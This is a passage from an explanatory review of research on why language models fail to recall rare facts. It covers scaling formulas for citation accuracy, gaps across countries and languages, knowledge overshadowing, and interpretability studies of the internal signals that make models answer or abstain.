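P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, z is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, and the predicted quality is 0.35. The table gives other predictions.

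| Model size | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Given these coefficients, a model needs to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. With a tenth as many works, log₁₀ S falls by 1 and z falls by 0.46. To restore z, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46/1.48, or 0.31, and 10 to the power of 0.31 is about 2. To do as well on rural dropout prevention, with 32 works, as on "climate change", with 1.2 million, a model would have to be about 27 times as large. Extra text makes up for smaller size much less effectively, since a model with a tenth of the parameters would need a topic with over 1,600 times as many works.

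Larger models tend to recall more facts, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a closed model's size from the facts it can recall. The paper argues that better training methods can make reasoning more compact, but stored facts still take up a minimum amount of space.

### Recall as a signal against noise

Smith and colleagues explain their formula with superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in. The stored facts overlap, so when the network retrieves one, it also picks up faint traces of others. These traces are the noise. The typical overlap between two facts is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of directions, so a larger model has less noise. The signal is the strength of the stored fact, which grows with how often the fact appears in the training text.

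On this account, a model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the noise. Both are assumed to follow power laws, so their ratio depends on the product of size and frequency. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum in the formula. A rare fact could then leave a trace too weak to retrieve, which would fit the finding in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that large models store many facts they fail to recall.

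The experiment did not examine any model's internals, so it cannot confirm this explanation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the logistic function because it is convenient and bounded, and that their theory does not require it.

The weakest models mostly repeated a few familiar names. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and cited a "Smith" on all 24 topics.

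### How well the formula fits

The formula explains 60% of the variation (R² = 0.60) across the 384 pairs of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 points.

Smith and colleagues also report an R² of 0.74 to 0.94 within individual model families, such as Llama or Gemma. These figures come from an easier test, which measures how closely a straight line fits each family's average scores when plotted against model size alone, ignoring topic frequency. Each family has only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well. Differences between families are large. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for Qwen3 8B without its reasoning mode.

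37 of the 38 models tended to do better on topics with more literature, and the median rank correlation was 0.55. The correlation was close to zero for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, even though it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural dropout prevention (their published coefficients give about 33 trillion). Either figure is far beyond the largest model in the fit. The near-zero correlation also suggests that DeepSeek V4 Pro handled most topics with little literature about as well as those with more, so its worst topic may be a poor basis for a forecast.

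The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Highly cited papers appear in more reference lists, so the larger model seems to recall details that its training text repeated less often. This comparison does not depend on the OpenAlex counts for whole topics. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1, which reproduced almost word for word the details of computer science papers with more than about 1,000 citations.

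### What the reference test measured

OpenAlex counts are only a proxy for training text. They show how many scholarly works mention a topic in the title or abstract, but not how many of those works a developer used for training, or how many news articles and web pages cover it.

They also don't separate the number of different works on a topic from how often the training text repeats each one. A model asked for ten works on education can choose the most famous from millions. For rural dropout prevention, ten works would be nearly a third of the indexed literature. Some of the drop in quality may therefore come from the smaller choice of famous works, even if the model had learned each work equally well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the two effects and that models may list the references they recall best.

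Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided the proxy by counting mentions in the text that open models had trained on. Answers were more accurate for people and things with more mentions, but the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.15 across ten models after accounting for how common the name in the question was. Single right-or-wrong answers usually give lower correlations than topic averages, so this doesn't contradict the stronger pattern that Smith and colleagues found. It does mean that mention counts are a poor guide to whether any one answer will be right. The name used in the question also matters. Pythia-12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

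Another problem is that Smith and colleagues' prompt asked for ten references and added, "Only provide the list. No commentary, questions, or explanations." A model that could recall only three papers could not list them and indicate that the list was incomplete without breaking these instructions. The models supplied almost 98% of the references requested, and only one of the 912 requests ended in a refusal. The formula therefore describes the quality of answers when models are pressed to answer, not how often they would invent references in ordinary conversation.

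In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), models varied more in how many references they gave. Ten models received identical prompts, and two small GPT-5 models gave between 3,200 and 3,600 citations each, while the others gave between 5,393 and 9,117. Those two also had the lowest rates of invented citations, 11.4% and 23.3%, compared with 56.8% for the worst model. They may have left out references they were less certain of, or they may just tend to produce shorter lists. The lack of an option to abstain is a smaller problem when comparing topics, because Smith and colleagues gave the same instruction for all of them.

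### Gaps between countries

Training text covers countries as unevenly as it covers people. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared far more often than most.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on recall by asking eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were about official population and health statistics, such as fertility rates. It asked each question in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria. The table gives average accuracy.

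| Country asked about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| United States | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the models were about 30 points less accurate on Nigeria than on the other two countries. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions, but no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language.

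The total amount of text about a country doesn't explain this well, because the models did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom even though there is far more text online about the United States. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the form of the text matters, because Nigerian statistics are public but mostly sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. This fits the earlier finding that a model needs documents in which the subject and the answer appear together. British and American statistics probably also appear in many more news articles.

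The gap may be narrower than reported, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one report, the country's 2024 health survey. Only three questions rely on the 2006 census, too few to support Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that the age of the statistics makes no difference.

In a later test in English covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of questions about politics and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26.0% of those about statistics. A model can therefore have a large gap on one kind of fact about a country and almost none on another. Testing it only on capitals and leaders would overstate how well it knows Africa.

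Comparisons between continents are less consistent. In *ListQA* (2026), models of all families and sizes did worst on African and Asian content. The overall score barely reflects this, because 78% of the questions come from North American content. But in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B scored 66% on questions about Africa and 59% on questions about Europe. Both benchmarks use different questions for each continent, so differences in difficulty could raise or lower any of these scores. The matched questions in *NaijaFacts* are therefore better evidence.

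Accuracy also differs between countries that share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on words used in different countries, and the models generally scored highest for Spain. On yes-or-no questions, scores tended to be higher for countries with more digital resources, although 21 countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

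Users may not notice these gaps. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), four large open models declined to answer fewer than 0.1% of factual questions about countries. Someone asking about a country that appears in little training text would almost always get an answer, even if the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

### Gaps between languages

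In *NaijaFacts*, switching from English to Yorùbá also lowered accuracy, by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the other two countries. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that switching languages lowers accuracy most where a model has more knowledge to lose. But the proportional loss was nearly the same for all three countries, at 44% to 47% of the accuracy in English.

The strongest models largely avoided this loss. On the British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored on average at most 6 points lower in the Nigerian languages than in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy. Both of the latter models had given many of the same facts correctly in English, so their loss reflects weakness in the Nigerian languages rather than missing facts.

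Afolabi and colleagues tested whether models had learned the Nigerian facts but could not express them, by asking questions in the Nigerian languages and requesting answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language. They conclude that the models had not learned the facts, but the models may have failed to process the questions, which were still in languages such as Yorùbá. Repeating the test on the British questions would have been more informative, because the models had learned many of those facts.

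da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tested understanding separately from recall. They gave models a passage to answer from and changed only the language of the passage. Answers were still worse than in English, particularly in languages with less training text. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies of model internals that point to two other possible failures: the model may not connect a question to knowledge it shares across languages, or it may retrieve the right idea but produce the wrong word. A low score in Yorùbá could therefore come from a missing fact, a misunderstood question or a failure to retrieve or express the answer.

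### What the correlations cannot show

Topics with little training text are also often narrower, and their facts may appear mainly in tables or in languages that the model handles badly. Any of these differences could lower accuracy and make the number of documents seem more important than it is. The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because newer models are often both larger and trained on better data. Smith and colleagues could not vary size and coverage independently. Their 384 observations also come from only 16 models and 24 topics, so the published margins of error are too narrow.

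A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a developer added more text about a rare subject. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on documents containing updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the person or place it described had appeared in the model's original training text. Updates about common subjects improved recall briefly before it declined, while updates about rare ones had little effect, and the models never learned some of them. Ten new documents about Paris may therefore teach a model more than ten about a village that rarely appeared in its original training text. Counts of relevant documents may partly measure how much a model has already learned about the surrounding subject.

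The retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it changed the training text. But it removed whole documents, along with everything else they contained, and both of its models did badly on rare facts. To find out how many times a rare fact must be repeated for a model to learn it, researchers would have to train models on invented facts that appear a chosen number of times, while keeping the rest of the text the same.

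## Experiments on whether rare facts are stored or merely hard to recall

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had randomly chosen details, such as a birth date, university and employer, which the biographies stated in varied wording and order. Because the people did not exist, the researchers knew exactly how often each fact had appeared in each model's training data.

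The researchers measured what the models learned in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits, and all of one person's details except the name take 47.6. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's details needed the capacity of about 24 parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, so the same details needed about 48 parameters.

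At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites two later estimates. Morris and colleagues (2025) put capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, but Lu and colleagues (2024) calculated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

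Other training text can also keep a model from learning a fact. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but the models' capacity for the useful facts, which still appeared 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. Capacity did not fall when the filler repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people.

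Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A hundred appearances can therefore be enough in one training set and far too few in another. Most long-tail facts appear much less often, so these experiments provide little evidence about a fact that appears three times.

### Memorized but out of reach

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), an earlier part of the same series, showed that a model can memorize a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. The researchers trained a model on a single biography for each of 100,000 invented people, repeating the set 540 times, and it learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It answered only 9.7% correctly, and neither a larger model nor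 more repetition solved the problem. When the model was trained on five differently worded and ordered biographies per person, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state. With one biography per person, the classifiers could identify the employer from the name alone only about 2% of the time. The employer became readable just before it appeared in the text, after the birth date, university and other details. The model had apparently linked the employer to those details rather than to the name, which is all that a question supplies. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read almost all the details from the name alone.

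A fact that appears in few documents usually also appears in few wordings, so rare facts seem especially likely to be stored but hard to recall. Web text offers some protection because it contains many questions and many varied descriptions of well-known people. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Including varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved recall of people with only one.

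### Ten tests of one fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers at Google and the Technion looked for the same problem in 13 models trained on real text. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it cannot recall. They could not inspect the weights of commercial models, so they relied on behavior. They count a fact as stored, or "encoded", if the model can supply it when shown the text that originally preceded it.

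The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tests for each. One is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

| Tests | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the Wikipedia article, ending just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | Much the same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
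| Two direct questions | Only a question asking which bassist formed the band with the three musicians, once in the article's wording and once in everyday language | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with them, again in two wordings | Love and Money |
| Four multiple-choice questions | The four questions above, each with four options | Same as above |

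Each model took every test eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. A model with three correct answers, one wrong answer and four too vague or evasive to grade would score 0.75 and pass.

The researchers count a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tests that include the article's text. They count it as known only if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. They asked these questions with and without "thinking", the text a model generates to work through a question before it answers. They always turned thinking off in the storage tests, to make it harder for a model to work out a fact it had not stored.

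Based on the results, each fact falls into one of five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, included here in versions with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Stored? | All four questions right? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
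| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

If a model completed the article with Paterson's name but could not name the band when asked about him, that would be a recall failure, unless thinking helped it answer. If it failed both storage tests and the questions, that would be an encoding failure.

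Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having stored them. With thinking, this share fell to 11% to 12%, so most of the remaining errors were failures to recall stored facts.

In the Gemma models, greater size seems to have improved both storage and recall. The share of stored facts that the models recalled directly rose from about 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The researchers conclude from these models that greater size increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve recall. Recall failures did rise from 13.0% of facts in the smallest model to 31.6% in the largest, but the largest model had also stored far more facts that it could fail to recall.

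### Rare facts and reversed questions

The researchers used Wikipedia page views to measure how rare a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed.

Together, these figures mean the model directly recalled about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so nearly all of the gap came from recall. The gap in recall was also larger than the gap in storage in nine other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models, which had failed to store many of the rare facts.

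Models also had more trouble when a question reversed the order in which the article introduced its subjects, a problem known as the reversal curse. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of stored facts but both reverse questions for only 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had stored the connection in both directions but could not produce the answer without seeing it among the options.

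A correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that a model has stored the fact, though, because the model can rule out options. For example, one of the four options for Paterson's band is Friends Again, which is mentioned in the question as the other musicians' former band.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered a much smaller share of the facts that they had not stored, 5% to 15% according to Google's summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and up to 20% according to one passage of the paper. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

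Most of these facts need no chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. The researchers consider three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so one of eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts. Or it might bring up related material that helps the model recall the stored fact, much as the text of the article does.

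Models trained to think also became more consistent, giving the right answer in nearly all eight attempts more often than before, so greater variety does not explain their results. In contrast, Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time. Generating more text may therefore not be enough to improve recall.

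It is harder to tell whether thinking helps a model recall facts or deduce them. The researchers favor recall because thinking helped much more with stored facts than with unstored ones. But facts that a model fails to supply even in context may also be more obscure and harder to deduce. The comparison also rests on few cases for the best models, since Gemini 3 Pro had failed to store only about 40 of the facts.

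### How far the result reaches

The researchers picked facts that models were likely to have stored, so that the benchmark could also measure small models. They took them from the opening summaries of articles on Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training. Even the least viewed articles may be well covered compared with an obituary on a single web page. The 95% to 98% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the long tail a model has stored. We can infer little from it about the Nigerian health statistics in PDF tables on which models did badly, and nothing about facts that never reached the training text.

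In the storage tests, a model might also infer a fact from the passage. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and their content can narrow the answer considerably. For example, an article about someone's career in Lisbon makes Portuguese cities likelier answers to a question about birthplace. The researchers selected facts that seemed hard to guess, and the passages evidently don't make the answers obvious, because the smallest Gemma model had stored only 14% of the facts by this measure. But a stronger model can infer more from the same text. Testing models on articles about events after their training cutoff would show how often they succeed without having stored the facts.

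Such inferences would also complicate the results on thinking. If a model could infer a person's birthplace from the article, it might also recall the person's career while thinking and infer the birthplace from that. The test would then count a deduced fact as a recovered one.

The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each test or question, independently of the others, it would appear to have stored 96% of the facts but to know only 41%. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real distortion is smaller. On direct questions alone, which are a fairer guide, GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had stored.

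Coverage still explains well which facts a model gets wrong, since the models did worse on rare facts with or without thinking. For Wikipedia facts in the strongest models, low coverage seems mostly to make a fact hard to recall. In smaller models, and for facts that appear in much less text, failure to store the fact is still a likely cause of errors. The retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues fits either explanation, because deleting documents removes both the repetitions that help a model store a fact and the varied wordings that help it recall one.

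### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Language models sometimes give a more common fact in place of a rarer one that shares its context. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. They asked OLMo 7B, an open model, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The model in effect answered a simpler question that left out the word "female".

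The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's training text and none of female ones. If that count were complete, the model would have had no rarer fact to displace, and the error would be an ordinary gap in coverage. (It probably isn't complete, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, controlled the frequencies by training models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen word pieces. Each group of statements shared most of its text, and a short distinguishing part determined the answer. One answer appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The training text contained no false statements, so any mixing of the two answers came from the model.

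They also fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary language. In one set, five events take place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs when the model places the Istanbul event in Dubai. The relative hallucination rate, R, is how often this happens divided by how often the model correctly gives Dubai for the Dubai events. If the model gives Dubai for 45% of Istanbul events and 90% of Dubai events, R is 50%.

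Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the popularity ratio, P:

R = α·log(P/P_c)

Here, α and P_c are constants fitted to the data, so each tenfold increase in P adds the same number of percentage points to R. Formulas of the same form describe the effects of model size and of relative length (the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part).

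When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on event locations in the 2024 experiments, R was 51.2% at a ratio of 10:1 and 74.4% at 100:1, so a tenfold increase in the ratio added 23.2 points. If R rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, it should be 60.4% at 25:1 (51.2 + 23.2 × log₁₀(2.5)) and 67.4% at 50:1. The measured rates were 59.4% and 67.8%.

The same line would pass 100% at a ratio of about 1,300:1, so the law cannot hold for the extreme imbalances in real training text. It predicts well within the tested range, where constants fitted to the random statements predicted R in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%. For a true rate of 50%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%.

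A model can easily overlook a distinguishing detail that is short relative to the rest of the prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one word of seven separates singers from other famous North Koreans, and a model completed the sentence with Kim Jong Un. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat was to be alive after time in Schrödinger's box, it correctly answered 0%. When they also described the rest of the thought experiment, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive. Both prompts included the fact that the cat was dead, so the model did not lack the information.

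It is less obvious whether the rarer fact was in the trained models' weights at all. Zhang and colleagues propose a decoding method that offers some evidence. It compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt's distinguishing words, and favors the answers those words make more likely. Suppose the full prompt gives Dubai a probability of 0.6 and Istanbul 0.3, while the prompt without those words gives them 0.7 and 0.05. The distinguishing words have made Istanbul six times as likely and Dubai slightly less likely, so the method picks Istanbul.

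This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the random statements from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training. The model could hardly have guessed random word pieces, so it must have stored many of the rarer facts it had failed to give.

### Does size make it worse?

Zhang and colleagues also report that overshadowing increases with model size, which they attribute to larger models' stronger tendency to generalize from common patterns. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give better references on thinly covered topics.

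Some of the evidence comes from comparing models from different families, which differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the 2024 experiments show a much smaller effect of size. On random statements, R averaged 77.3% for the model with 160 million parameters and 82.1% for the one with 2.8 billion, and it barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, followed Pythia models of four sizes through training on similar random statements. Overshadowing began and ended earlier in the larger models. At first, the models reduced their errors mostly by learning the common statements. The rare statements then accounted for a growing share of the remaining errors, which further training corrected. A larger model could therefore show more or less overshadowing than a smaller one, depending on when in training the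 researchers measured them.

Recovery was slower with larger datasets, which contained more rare statements to learn. The models saw every rare statement on each pass through the data. In ordinary pretraining, a rare fact may appear only once or a few times, so a model may never recover.

R measures one particular error, giving the popular fact in place of the rare one, and not accuracy. A small model can have a low R on rare facts because it gives other wrong answers instead. So a larger model may get more rare facts right and still be more likely to give the popular fact when it is wrong.

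## Signals inside the model that distinguish known from unknown

A model with a reliable internal signal of which facts it could recall could decline to answer questions about the rest. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that transformers have no such signal. Researchers have looked for one inside models, after they process a question and before they produce the first word of an answer. They have found a strong signal of whether a subject is familiar and a weaker one of whether the answer will be right.

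### Reading and changing activations

A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Its weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the prompt.

The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used to find where a model had stored a person's employer. To build a probe for correctness, researchers record the activations at the end of each question, let the model answer, and mark the answers. They can then average the activations separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong, and draw a line between the two averages. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that line.

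The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer correctly than to a random question the model will answer wrongly. A probe that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. They then strengthen or weaken it while the model is running to test whether it affects the answer. This test matters because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

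### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

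Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then asked the chat version of that model 100 questions about unknown subjects, some of which it normally declined to answer. It declined almost all of them when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and far fewer when they removed the feature's direction from the weights. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

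These features already existed in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, so post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer. The "unknown" feature also reduced the flow of information from the name to the place where the answer begins, which interfered with recall itself.

### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced longer chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, mapped how the features activated or suppressed one another, and tested the main links by changing features in Haiku itself.

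Anthropic found a group of "can't answer" features that lead Claude Haiku to decline. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, so Haiku declines by default, which Anthropic called counterintuitive. When a familiar subject activates "known answer" features and these suppress the "can't answer" group, Haiku answers. The table shows four cases.

| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Response |
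|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strongly active | Suppressed | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Too weak to suppress the others | Active | Declines |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Names a paper Karpathy did not write |

Batkin is an unfamiliar name, and Batson is a researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher. When asked for one of his papers, Haiku named a famous AI paper by other people. Its features for a familiar name had apparently suppressed its default of declining to answer, even though it could not supply a correct title.

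Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Weakening them sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical". In the Karpathy case, weakening them enough made it decline.

However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and many effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are selected successes. These cases show that the circuit exists, but not how often it determines Haiku's answers. The Karpathy case also does not show that a correct title was missing from the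 weights, since Haiku may have stored one and failed to recall it.

### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. One includes questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events. The other two include questions whose answer is missing from the supplied text.

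Before producing a word, a model scores every possible next token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately". If this difference, or margin, is positive, it suggests that the model will answer. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The margin's sign matched whether the models then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

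The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% to 41%, depending on the model). The models therefore responded to signs that a question had no answer, but often not strongly enough to abstain.

To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers gave each candidate part a dial. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the dials toward "on" and, in a separate run, toward "off". They labeled parts "commitment-promoting" if they stayed on when pushed toward off, and "abstention-promoting" if they stayed off when pushed toward on. Together, the two groups made up 5.2% of all parts in the median model.

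The push toward answering built up through most of the network. Where a model did abstain, the margin fell sharply only in about the last fifth of the layers. The parts that favor abstention also had less influence:

| Change to the network | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting parts amplified up to 3 times | 41.8% | 21.0% |
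| Abstention-promoting parts amplified up to 3 times | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts a thousandfold still left many unanswerable questions answered.

The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" don't always describe what the parts do. The training method can label a part "abstention-promoting" even if it pushes toward answering on every question, as long as it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. Removing the commitment-promoting parts turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions (31.7% against 3.4%), the opposite of what their name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and that it was much worse at this without them.

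The study supports the earlier finding that a model can answer even when its internal activity indicates that it should abstain. A small classifier that read the circuit's activity was right about whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. But in these ten models, a push toward answering comes first and abstention is a late correction, unlike in Haiku, where declining is the default and familiarity overrides it.

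Both results may be true, because the models and questions differ. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so they didn't directly test what happens when a name is familiar but the fact is not.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how well a probe can predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be correct. They trained probes on TriviaQA questions for six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

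| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Other trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

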